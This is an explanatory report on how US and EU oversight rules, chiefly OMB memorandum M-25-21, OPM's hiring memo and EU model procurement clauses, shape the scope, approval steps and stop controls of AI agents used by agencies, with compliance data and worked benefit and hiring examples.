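# Human oversight rules for AI agents bought by governments, banks and health organisations

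## How human oversight rules reach an AI agent through its buyer

Human oversight rules are the statutes, regulations, contract terms and official guidance under which a person must be able to understand, check, override or stop an AI system. In the United States and the European Union, they matter most where public bodies, banks, insurers and hospitals use AI in decisions about who gets a benefit, a loan, a job or a course of treatment. Many of these rules place the duty on the organisation that buys and uses the system and do not address the company that built it. The vendor still has to take them into account, because buyers bound by them need a product that lets a person take charge.

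More and more of those products are AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as advising on them. The exact requirements of each rule determine how strictly an agent is limited to narrow tasks and human sign-off, and where it has more freedom.

### What an agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and can act through tools such as databases, email or payment systems. The definition isn't settled, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the usual features: some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps towards a user's goal. Older generative AI produces text or images for a person to use, while agents connect to other software and act there. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber agency, and its Five Eyes partners stress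 this difference in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

A city office might use an AI agent to process housing benefit applications. When an application arrives overnight, the agent reads the form and payslips, checks the stated income against a payroll database, finds that the tenancy agreement is missing and emails the applicant for it. When the applicant replies two days later, the agent works out the entitlement, records an approval or refusal, and sends the letter. A chatbot could draft the same letter, but a clerk would have to do everything else.

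The AI tools that American states have bought for food aid do less than this. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan's tool looks for errors before a case is approved, that Nevada's gives cases a risk score, and that officials in both states say the tools assist caseworkers and do not replace them. The Michigan tool ran 17,500 reviews in three months and found $150,000 in potential payment errors. The state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly, so outsiders cannot tell how much caseworkers have to correct.

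### Scope, approval and the stop button

People who talk about keeping "a human in the loop" tend to conflate three design properties. One is scope, the set of tasks, data and tools open to the agent. Scope depends on which systems the agent can reach and whether it can change them or only read them. A housing-benefit agent with narrow scope might be able to read claim files and email applicants, but not see tax records or release money.

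An approval step requires the agent to wait for a person's decision, such as a clerk's signature on each refusal, before it acts. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's designers choose how often it has to wait, however capable the model is. They grade agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

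Human oversight also includes being able to inspect the system, through logs and a live view of its work, and to stop it.

Each property can exist without the other two. A benefit agent that only requests missing documents has a limited scope, even if no clerk approves its emails and no log records them. An agent that can use every database in the city, keeps no log, and needs a signature before each refusal has an approval step but almost no limit on scope. A third agent might approve and refuse claims by itself, across all the city's benefits, while a supervisor watches a dashboard with a stop button.

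Real products mix the three just as freely. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information and correspondence with developers. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent can work across the web but needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as a checkout. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, has no such approval steps, and its users cannot easily intervene until it finishes. HubSpot's Breeze agents work mainly inside a company's own databases and tools. A newly set-up Breeze agent requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it, and the index found no documented way to stop them. Of the 30 agents, 20 had a documented pause or stop mechanism. These findings cover only what was documented at the end of 2025, so some of the other agents may have an undocumented stop button. The index also left out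 single-domain products, which probably include the kind of agent a benefits office would buy.

A rule requiring approval therefore does not by itself narrow the agent's scope. If the law requires a clerk to sign every refusal, the agent may still read tax files it does not need, choose which documents to demand, and write the summary the clerk relies on. It may also grant claims without human review.

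Because signatures take staff time, an approval requirement may lead a buyer to hand over fewer kinds of decision, which narrows the agent's scope indirectly. But a buyer short of staff may prefer to drop the signatures. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reported that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, thinks his agency no longer has the resources for a human in the loop. In place of approval, he wants agents with a narrow scope ("minimal privileges, minimal role"), and would let them run without a person only on well-protected networks. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection disagreed at the same event.

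*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) makes the engineering case for Rojas's trade. One user could have dozens of agents taking thousands of decisions a day, more than anyone can approve, and people who try start approving by reflex. The paper instead proposes setting limits in advance on budgets, data tiers and request rates, and asking for human approval only when something looks anomalous. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) also treats approval as one safeguard among several. At one of its five levels, an agent running a whole workflow may act without approval if staff can reverse the action or some other mitigation is in place.

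A buyer can set different levels of human oversight for different tasks. Dayos, a Singapore software company whose case study IMDA includes, scored each type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. The remaining 10%, including security changes, are outside its scope. On that scale, a request for a missing payslip would rank low and a refusal of housing benefit much higher, because rent falls due while the applicant waits for someone to correct any mistake.

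### Before, during and after the decision

Organisations can oversee an agent's actions in advance by requiring a person to approve them. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments, permanent deletion of data and final decisions in health care. The weakness of approval steps is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A clerk who has signed 200 correct refusals is less likely to notice that the next one is wrong. IMDA suggests that organisations track how often reviewers override the agent and how fast they respond, but neither measure alone is enough to show whether reviewers are checking properly. A low override rate can mean that the clerk is rubber-stamping or that the agent is seldom wrong. Telling these apart requires testing reviewers on cases with known answers, as experiments on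 automation bias do.

For oversight during operation, ASD (2026) lists live monitoring, alerts for anomalous or unauthorised behaviour, logging, and mechanisms to interrupt or halt the agent. With these measures, the supervisor watches the system rather than each case, so an error that looks ordinary, such as a misread payslip, will probably go unnoticed. The stop control can also be too broad to use. Staufer and colleagues found that on some enterprise platforms the only option is to stop all agents or withdraw the deployment, and a benefits manager will hesitate to freeze every claim in the city over one odd refusal.

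Oversight after the event means audits, complaints and appeals. US federal agencies must offer remedies or appeals to people affected by AI-enabled decisions, as Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* explains. Later review can also show how widespread errors are, which a clerk handling one case at a time would not see. Michigan's earlier MiDAS system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in its first two years, Blake writes, and when the state reviewed 22,000 fraud determinations, it found no fraud in 93% of them. By then the accusations had already gone out. Appeals also miss some errors, because they depend on applicants to complain, and a person whom the agent wrongly pays has no reason to do so.

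### From the buyer's duty to the product

Suppose a rule requires a city to ensure that a person can override its AI benefits agent. Unless the city builds its own software, it has to buy that ability, and the duty passes to the vendor in stages.

The process starts with planning. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets out the procedure for US federal agencies. Before buying, agencies must identify the uses they can reasonably foresee, according to *OMB Issues Memoranda on Use and Acquisition of AI by Federal Agencies*, a commentary by the law firm PilieroMazza. The results feed into the tender specification, which lists the features a bid must offer. In the city's case, the duty to allow overrides might become a queue in which proposed refusals wait for a clerk, a field for the clerk's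 reasons, and a log of both. A vendor whose product lacks the queue would have to build one to compete for the contract.

The contract commits the supplier to providing those features. Public bodies in Europe can take the wording from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a template for systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. The template is non-binding, as Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* points out, and the Commission does not present it as an official position. Its oversight clause requires the supplier to design the system so that staff can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

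That list contains no approval step. A buyer that wants one has to write it into an optional annex, which the template leaves blank. The buyer sets the agent's scope in another blank, the description of the intended purpose, meaning the use for which the buyer wants the system and against which the supplier tests it. "Processing benefit claims" describes a broad agent, while "checking housing-benefit claims for missing documents and drafting requests for them" describes a narrow one. If the supplier later makes an unplanned change that alters this purpose, it must repeat its conformity assessment. The buyer also needs access limits in the specification, because neither description would physically keep the agent out of other databases.

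Documentation and audit rights let the buyer check what it has bought. The supplier hands over technical documentation and instructions for use on delivery. The system must record events automatically, but real-time access to the logs is optional. The buyer may audit once a calendar year, or when the supplier substantially modifies the system. The supplier must make staff available for interview and open its premises. If the audit finds defects, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline, and a supplier that misses it is in default by operation of law.

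The clauses do not set out the consequences of default. They contain no termination right, so one has to come from the main agreement or general contract law. A buyer may need that right because it may have to stop using the agent. A separate OMB memorandum requires US agencies to stop using high-impact AI, the federal category for AI behind decisions with significant effects on people, if proper risk mitigation is not possible. An agency that cannot end its contract could end up paying for an agent it is not allowed to run.

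The arrangement is weakest where the supplier depends on other companies. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A business that builds its agent on someone else's platform cannot inspect the underlying model's behaviour, so it may make contractual commitments about things it does not control. Published material gives buyers little help, with no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. A buyer's duty can therefore narrow what an agent is used for. Where a vendor cannot offer adequate security and control features, IMDA advises organisations to consider another product or an in-house one, or to limit the agent's use, for instance by restricting its access to sensitive data.

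### Who can enforce what

The force of any of these duties in a dispute depends on the instrument behind it. The table runs from strongest to weakest.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Everyone within its terms, including vendors if it covers them | Courts, the authority that the statute names, and private persons if it gives them a right to sue |
| Regulation | Those whom the underlying statute lets the regulator reach | The regulator, through orders or penalties, and the courts |
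| Contract clause | The parties | The buyer or the vendor, through damages, withheld payment or termination |
| Binding internal memorandum | Agencies within the government | The issuing office and the agency's own leadership |
| Supervisory guidance | No one outside the supervisor | No one directly |

An EU regulation such as the AI Act is legislation, so it belongs in the top row. Contract clauses rank lower because they bind only those who sign. For example, an applicant refused by a city ordinarily cannot sue under the city's contract with its vendor. Between the parties, though, a clause with a deadline and a penalty can have more effect than a statute that nobody enforces. US federal contractors are also subject to the False Claims Act, which lets the government pursue false claims for payment. According to a commentary on JD Supra, the monitoring of AI contracts could lead to such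 cases.

An internal memorandum binds the agencies that receive it but gives applicants no easy way to go to court. Compliance can be patchy even inside government. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions mandated by key federal AI authorities. Vendors encounter the memorandum mostly through the contracts that agencies write to comply with it. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) calls such documents "intermediate instruments" because they convert general principles into structures and procedures.

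Bank supervisors' guidance does not have the force of law, as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation confirmed in a rule (FDIC, 2021). Several US regulators said at the time that they do not take enforcement action or issue supervisory criticism for non-compliance with guidance, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Issue Final Rules Clarifying Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021). The Federal Reserve's statement on the limits of guidance binds the Federal Reserve Board itself (eCFR, *Use of supervisory guidance*). But the same supervisors examine banks and can act against unsafe practices under their statutory powers, so banks have good reason to read the guidance closely.

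### Five questions for each rule

Five questions bring out how far a rule confines an agent, and make American and European rules comparable.

1. What triggers it? A rule may attach to a type of system, to a type of decision, or only to decisions against the person concerned.
2. Who must do what, and when? The duty may fall on the buyer, the vendor or a named professional, and may apply before the action, during operation or on appeal.
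3. What must the vendor build into the agent? It could be an approval step, a limit on tools and data, a log or a stop control. Some rules ask for nothing technical at all.
4. What follows a breach? A fine and the loss of a contract weigh differently with a vendor from an entry in an agency's annual report.
5. Which uses fall outside? Some exemptions cover a whole sector or a trial period. Others depend on how much of the decision a person is supposed to have made.

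## The US rule on high-impact AI in federal agencies

On 3 April 2025 OMB sent every federal department and agency the memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), which is mostly about adopting AI faster. OMB tells agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and to appoint a Chief AI Officer who will champion the technology. It also requires seven safeguards, called minimum practices, for the uses with the most serious consequences, which it calls high-impact AI.

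The memorandum covers AI that agencies build or buy, as well as AI that others run for them. It does not cover state food-aid programmes or city benefit offices. OMB also states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public. For uses that are not high-impact, the main provision on oversight is a general instruction that each agency write a policy on generative AI with "adequate safeguards and oversight mechanisms". How much oversight an AI agent gets in a federal agency therefore depends first on whether its use meets the definition of high-impact.

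### When a use counts as high-impact

AI is high-impact, in OMB's definition, when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six interests:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
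- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information

The effect may be good or bad for the person concerned, so an agent that grants pensions is as likely to qualify as one that refuses them. Actions count as well as decisions, and OMB warns elsewhere in the memorandum that risks arise even when a system "silently declines to take an action". For example, an applicant gets nothing if an agent never forwards the application to a clerk, even though the agent has made no visible decision.

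OMB applies the rule to AI systems that are "fully autonomous, partially autonomous, and not autonomous", with or without human oversight. It excludes robotic process automation and other software that only follows rules written by people. The rule therefore covers an agent built on a language model but not a script that rejects every application above an income limit, even though a rejection by the script affects the applicant just as much.

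OMB lists fifteen kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include deciding applications for federal benefits and loans, detecting benefit fraud, diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing foreign nationals who want to enter the country, and screening candidates for federal jobs. The list also covers controlling the movement of robots or vehicles that could badly injure someone, and translation if the response is legally binding or directly informs an agency's decision.

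The presumption of high impact applies only to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for what the agency does. It establishes that a benefits decision matters enough to count as high-impact, but not whether the AI or a member of staff made the decision.

OMB does not define "principal basis". It says a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so adding a reviewer does not by itself take an agent out of the category. But OMB adds in a footnote to the same paragraph that AI can be part of a decision process in a high-impact area and still fall outside the category, because its output is not a principal basis for the result. An agent probably falls outside if a clerk opens each file and decides on the evidence, with the agent's summary as one document among several, but probably not if the clerk confirms the agent's finding unless something looks odd. Both clerks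 may use the same screen and leave the same signature, and OMB does not ask for evidence that would distinguish them, such as how often clerks depart from the agent's finding.

Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow who analysed the agencies' disclosures, called the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it would be much easier to determine whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover far more, including software that turns a scanned form into text, which would then need a full impact assessment. OMB's test spares agencies that work but leaves a hard judgment to the agency that wants to use the tool. The government's personnel office, OPM, has since interpreted OMB's test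 in a way that probably excludes many hiring tools, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026).

### The seven minimum practices

An agency with a high-impact use must do the following, in OMB's order:

1. Test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects its expected use, and plan how to reduce the risks. If the vendor keeps its model and code closed, the agency can query the service and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results.
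2. Complete an impact assessment. Staff record the intended purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the costs, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it.
3. Monitor the system in use, with testing and periodic human review "where feasible", to catch changes in the AI, its data or its setting.
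4. Train the people who operate it, periodically and on that particular system, so that they can interpret and act on its output.
5. Provide human oversight, intervention and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An existing appeals process will do.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate, and use it in decisions about the AI.

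The rule requires testing and an impact assessment before launch without qualification, but it qualifies the practices that involve a person in individual cases with phrases such as "where feasible" and "when appropriate".

The impact assessment also comes closest to limiting an agent's scope. It must state the intended purpose and what the agency will reassess after a significant modification. OMB defines that as a change that makes earlier evaluations or training misleading, including a significant change of scope or purpose. If an agency let its agent send the refusal letters it used to draft for a clerk, the agency would have to reassess the agent, but the memorandum would not prohibit the change. OMB does not limit the tools or databases an agent can use.

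### What counts as suitable oversight

The practice on human oversight is two sentences long. The first requires agencies to have people who oversee the AI, can intervene and are accountable for it, in a way "suitable for high-impact use cases". The second requires a fail-safe against serious harm, but only where one is practicable and consistent with "existing agency practices".

OMB does not explain what makes oversight suitable. It does not mention an approval step, a power to override a particular output or a stop button. Under this wording, an agency could decide that a benefits agent needs a clerk's signature on every refusal, or that a supervisor with a dashboard is enough. An agency that chose the dashboard would have to defend that choice to its own reviewer in its own impact assessment.

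The fail-safe is more concrete, since it has to be part of the system or the process around it. For an agent that makes payments, the fail-safe might automatically halt the agent when the number of approvals jumps and pass the waiting cases to staff. But the duty has two conditions, and the one about "existing agency practices" is strange, because an agency that has never built fail-safes into its software could argue that it need not start with AI.

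A footnote to the fail-safe sentence covers systems that must act immediately, such as an AI safety mechanism that has to intervene automatically to prevent harm. OMB says that requiring a person to approve the mechanism's activation would not be practicable, but the agency must still work out suitable oversight and accountability.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) may have one such use, which Government Executive (2026) lists among the department's high-impact uses as "Forescout: AI Behavioral Anomaly Detection w/ Automated Enforcement". If such a system had to wait for a technician before cutting a suspicious device off a hospital network, an attack could spread. But if it cuts off the wrong device, a ward may lose equipment it needs. Oversight of a system that acts without waiting would consist of a log, an alert and a quick way to reconnect the device.

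The footnote seems to be an illustration of "practicable", since OMB nowhere requires approval in general. Little in the text supports reading it as the one exception to an unwritten rule that a person should approve high-impact actions whenever time allows. Such a rule would make M-25-21 fairly strict for benefits agents, because an application can usually wait an hour for a clerk.

OMB also collects little information on human oversight. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets nine questions on risk management for high-impact uses. Only one concerns human oversight, a multiple-choice question on whether the use has an appropriate fail-safe. No field records whether a person approves the system's actions or can reverse them. Agencies answer the nine questions only for fully deployed uses, so they don't have to answer any for an agent on trial.

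### Ways out of the minimum practices

The simplest way for an agency to avoid all seven practices is to find that a use of AI does not meet the definition of high-impact. If the use falls in one of the fifteen categories presumed to be high-impact, an official must notify the Chief AI Officer of the finding in writing. OMB does not require the officer to agree, but the officer may overrule the finding at any time. OMB can ask to see the finding, and the agency must normally publish a summary of it.

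The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made such a finding for ELITE, a tool that helps immigration officers choose which neighbourhoods to raid. According to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, DHS reasons that the tool's outputs, which include addresses extracted by AI, are not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on individuals. Officers decide where to go, but if they choose from a list produced by the software, the software has already ruled out most of the alternatives. The same problem arises with any agent that prepares a shortlist for a person.

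A waiver is harder to obtain. The Chief AI Officer may waive one or more practices for a specific application only if a written risk assessment shows that the practice would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate the decision, must recertify each waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The Agriculture Department official in Will's account described his agency as short of reviewers. Such an agency might try the second ground, but a tight budget alone may not be enough to show that the practice impedes critical operations.

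Pilots are exempt if they are "of limited scale and duration" and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. Where possible, people who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. OMB sets no maximum number of cases or months, so a vendor could place a highly autonomous agent in one federal office well before the agency completes an impact assessment.

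M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies need not apply the minimum practices to their other systems either. The rule also excludes basic and applied research, unless the research aims at an application for the agency's own use. The Defense Department must apply the practices outside its national security systems, but it does not have to list individual uses. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that the department had reported 378 AI uses as of February. The uses that the auditors examined included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

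### What OMB kept from 2024 and what it loosened

M-25-21 replaced *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Biden administration's OMB memo, known as M-24-10. OMB kept much of the structure, including the Chief AI Officers, the annual inventories and many of the minimum practices. It merged the 2024 memo's two categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, into one.

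OMB also changed the test for which AI uses the rule covers. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes the old test as whether the AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The new test is whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the outcome. An agent that summarises a file for a clerk may well meet only the old test.

The analysis matched uses by agency and name across the two years. Of the matched uses flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept the label in 2025 and 32 lost it. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was the principal-basis test. Nine were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the 32 included a system that triages threats at FBI field offices. Eight other uses gained the label. The new test therefore seems to have removed the label from a minority of uses, perhaps one in seven.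 However, the matches cover only about 60% of the uses flagged in 2024, and the comparison cannot show how agencies would have classified newer tools under the old test.

The 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, is stricter on timing than M-24-10. Agencies obtained extensions of up to a year for 206 uses under M-24-10, according to ICTworks' *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), but M-25-21 has no extension procedure. It gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to apply the practices or "safely discontinue" the AI functionality. They can keep the rest of the software. For example, an agency could turn off an agent's ability to approve claims and keep using the case-management screens.

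### Compliance since the April 2026 deadline

For 2025, agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI, of which 445, or 12.3%, were high-impact. They listed another 110 uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, which the dataset *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts separately. DHS's inventory had 49 of these, compared with 55 high-impact uses. The 2024 inventory had 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses, 16.5% of a smaller total.

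The share of AI uses labelled high-impact varies widely between agencies. VA classed 59% of its uses as high-impact, while the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which has the largest inventory in government, reported only two, according to FedScoop. VA runs hospitals and HHS mostly funds and regulates health care, which explains some of the gap. But Brookings counted 89 HHS uses that support health and medical services, so the two departments have probably also interpreted the definition differently.

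Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information on risk measures. This shows poor disclosure, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because a blank field can mean either a missing test or only missing paperwork, and because agencies first filed these inventories in the winter before the deadline.

For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by April. The answers and updated inventories showed that some agencies had complied and others had relabelled AI uses. Some agencies did not respond.

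| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported all practices in place for its one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal data |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the nine risk fields for 90 deployed uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| NASA | Had one high-impact use, with monitoring protocols unfinished and no completed independent review |
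| State | Retired one pilot; gave no information on appeals for its two other high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; had one deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Relabelled two deployed uses as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, HHS, Commerce, Transportation | Had posted no updated inventory |

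It appears that the Environmental Protection Agency should have switched off its remaining use, but FedScoop's account mentions no order from OMB to do so. FedScoop later reported that DHS posted its update months after the deadline. DHS's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, a face-matching app for immigration officers. According to FedScoop, the app was already in use in January while DHS was still working on the app's impact assessment. M-25-21 requires that assessment before deployment, although agencies had until April to document that they had put the practices in place.

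FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The one it described was for an Energy Department document-search tool at Los Alamos, which the department did not class as high-impact. Waivers may be rare because agencies find the practices manageable, but the 110 negative findings suggest that agencies may be using findings instead. A finding lifts all seven practices, while a waiver requires a risk assessment and annual renewal to lift even one. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, expects waivers to become more common as agencies refine their approach.

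### Agents in the inventories

The inventories give only a rough idea of how many federal systems are agents. OMB's form has a field for "AI classification", but none for the tools a system can use or the actions it can take alone. Names and descriptions offer some clues. Besides the anomaly detector, VA's high-impact uses include a voicebot for its call centres. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for the rest of government, and its list of AI use cases includes "agentic workflows". These link tasks such as compiling references to regulations, checking inputs and generating recommendations. They support contracting officers, who on that description still make the decision.

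The Energy Department's two relabelled uses were Microsoft's office assistant and, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio, which Microsoft sells as a tool for building agents. The office assistant seems unlikely to be a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, but Copilot Studio's impact depends on what staff build with it. A single label for the toolkit could cover both an agent that finds meeting rooms and one that screens job applicants.

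OMB allows agencies to report common commercial uses of AI collectively if they are not high-impact. Its list includes work that suits AI agents, such as booking travel accommodation, prioritising help-desk tickets and managing security controls. An AI agent that spends public money on travel without human approval could therefore have no separate entry.

OMB does not appear to have filled the gap with guidance written for agents. In early July 2026, the White House list of memoranda ran to M-26-15 of 24 June and contained no title on AI agents and no replacement for M-25-21. Agencies were still applying M-25-21, which is written in terms of AI "outputs", to agents that take actions.

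### A benefits agent under M-25-21

Suppose a federal agency pays a disability benefit and receives 10,000 applications a month. Its AI agent reads each form and the medical records and checks the applicant's earnings. It approves the 6,000 clearest cases on its own and orders payment. It sends the other 4,000 to staff with a note on what is missing or contradictory.

Deciding requests for federal benefits is one of the categories presumed to be high-impact. No person contributes to the decision in the 6,000 approvals, so the agent's output is a principal basis for them on any reading of the rule. The 4,000 referrals are arguably different. If staff decide each one from the file, the agency could record a finding that this part of the system is not high-impact, since OMB applies the rule to the AI functionality and not to the whole information system. The agency would be unwise to rely on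 that finding, because the agent also decides who joins the slower queue, and a two-month delay is a significant effect for an applicant without income.

Before launch, the agency would run the agent on old applications with known outcomes and count the wrong approvals. It would then write the impact assessment, have an uninvolved colleague review it, and get an official to sign it. Staff who receive the referrals would need training on what the agent tends to miss. If the agent pays someone too little, that person must be able to get a human review.

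None of these requirements oblige a clerk to approve each of the 6,000 monthly payments. The agency could satisfy the oversight practice with a daily limit on the money the agent can commit, a control that halts payments, and regular checks on a sample. If 1% of the automatic approvals are wrong, 60 people a month receive money that the agency may later demand back. A monthly check of 300 approvals would find about three of them. Several months of checks would be enough to estimate the error rate, but the other 57 people each month would not be told of the mistake until someone found it.

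The agency might start with a pilot in one region, which would spare it most of this work for a time. It might also let the agent refuse the applications that most clearly fail. That would be a significant modification, so the agency would have to reassess the system, and refused applicants should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal. M-25-21 would still not require anyone to check a refusal before the letter went out. To find out whether it could issue refusals without that check, the agency would have to look at other laws, starting with the statute that created the benefit.

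## Federal hiring: when human review takes a use outside the rule

M-25-21 does not specify how much an official must do before an AI output stops being a principal basis for a decision. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the federal civil service, addressed this question for hiring on 27 August 2026 in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. This is a memorandum from OPM's director, Scott Kupor, to the heads of all agencies, with a table of seven common uses and model wording for the paperwork. Kupor wants agencies to adopt AI faster and writes that they may be harming the efficiency and quality of hiring by not using it.

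OPM says that M-25-21 controls if it conflicts with the memorandum. OPM consulted OMB on its assessments, but says that they are not official OMB determinations and that each agency must still make its own. An agency that followed OPM's table could therefore still breach M-25-21, although OMB would find it awkward to object to reasoning it had been consulted on. Rejected applicants cannot enforce either document in court.

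### Whose reasoning justifies the decision

OMB presumes that screening job candidates is a high-impact use of AI, but OPM says an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an appropriate official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic of the decision and adopts the result. OPM repeats OMB's point that human oversight does not by itself exempt a use, but argues that the official's work gives the decision its own justification, so it would stand on the applicant's documents even if nobody had seen the AI output.

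OPM calls the test "functional, not formal". The agency has to identify what actually justifies the decision in its documented workflow, and a signature alone is not enough. If officials in practice approve outputs without checking the record, the use is high-impact even if the documented workflow includes a review step.

The wording of M-25-21 weakens OPM's reading. OPM asks whether the official's judgment "rather than the AI output" supplied the justification, which treats the two as alternatives. But OMB wrote "a principal basis", which allows more than one. A manager who reads an application carefully and also gives heavy weight to the agent's assessment may have two principal bases for the decision, in which case M-25-21 arguably still covers the agent. OMB also warns that AI creates risks whether or not the people involved know how far it influenced them. An official can sincerely record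 a reason as independent even though it came from the agent's assessment.

### One résumé-screening agent, three designs

Suppose an agency advertises for a budget analyst, requires a year of relevant experience, and receives 400 applications. One method agencies already use is a structured résumé review. OPM describes this as a trained panel of two or more subject-matter experts agreeing on whether each applicant passes. The agency wants an AI agent to do some of the screening.

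The agent could summarise each application against the requirements and link every statement to the line of the résumé it came from. OPM would typically not consider this use high-impact, as long as an authorised official reviews the entire package and decides on that basis. The official may use the summary but must justify the decision from the underlying documents. The agent's output must identify the documents behind each determination, and the official must be able to open them. The agency must also establish the agent's accuracy through sampling and quality checks, especially for determinations that would remove an applicant.

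Links make false statements easy to catch but do little to reveal omissions. If the agent reports five months of budget work and overlooks an earlier job with eight more, every link will still support the statement it's attached to. The official will find the missing job only by reading the résumé.

Reading everything also uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. At ten minutes each, 400 applications take 67 hours. If the summaries cut the time to six minutes each, the agency saves about 27 hours. At one minute each, it would save 60 hours, but nobody could credibly claim to have reviewed the entire package. OPM's wording is not quite consistent, because OPM calls for enough sampling "to support the official's reliance" on the agent but also requires a decision that doesn't depend on it.

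In a second design, the agent proposes rejecting 150 of the 400 applicants as unqualified and gives a reason for each, such as "no evidence of a full year of budget work". OPM again regards this as typically not high-impact if an official reviews the whole package and decides from it, but it asks for more in the file. The rationale must cite the specific application material and the factors from the job analysis (the agency's study of the post's duties and skills). The file must also record the official's independent conclusion. If the official restates the agent's reason without verifying it against the application, the agency should treat the use as high-impact.

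An official who has checked the résumé and agrees with the agent may well write the same sentence as one who has checked nothing. To tell them apart, the file needs a record of the checking, perhaps a note that the official considered the earlier job and why it did not count. OPM, like OMB, does not ask how often officials depart from the agent's proposals, so much depends on how the software is designed. The file will contain better evidence of independent judgment if the software makes the official enter a conclusion before it shows the agent's reason than if it fills in the reason and offers a "confirm" button.

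In the most autonomous design, the agent scores all 400 applicants against the crediting plan (the agency's scoring guide for the job), ranks them, and sends the top 15 to the hiring manager without anyone checking the scores. By OPM's reasoning, this use is high-impact because no independent record supports the result. It would still be high-impact with an official certifying the ranking if that official could not review how the agent arrived at the scores, or if the scores could not be traced to the plan and the applicants' responses. The agency may still use the agent, but it must apply the minimum practices or obtain a waiver.

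According to OPM, however, even AI ranking is typically not high-impact if an official certifies the plan and the results, considers the entire package, and justifies the outcome from the record. Each score must be traceable to elements of the plan and to the applicant's responses, so that the official can confirm that the score follows from the plan. The official may review how the score was derived "in summary form".

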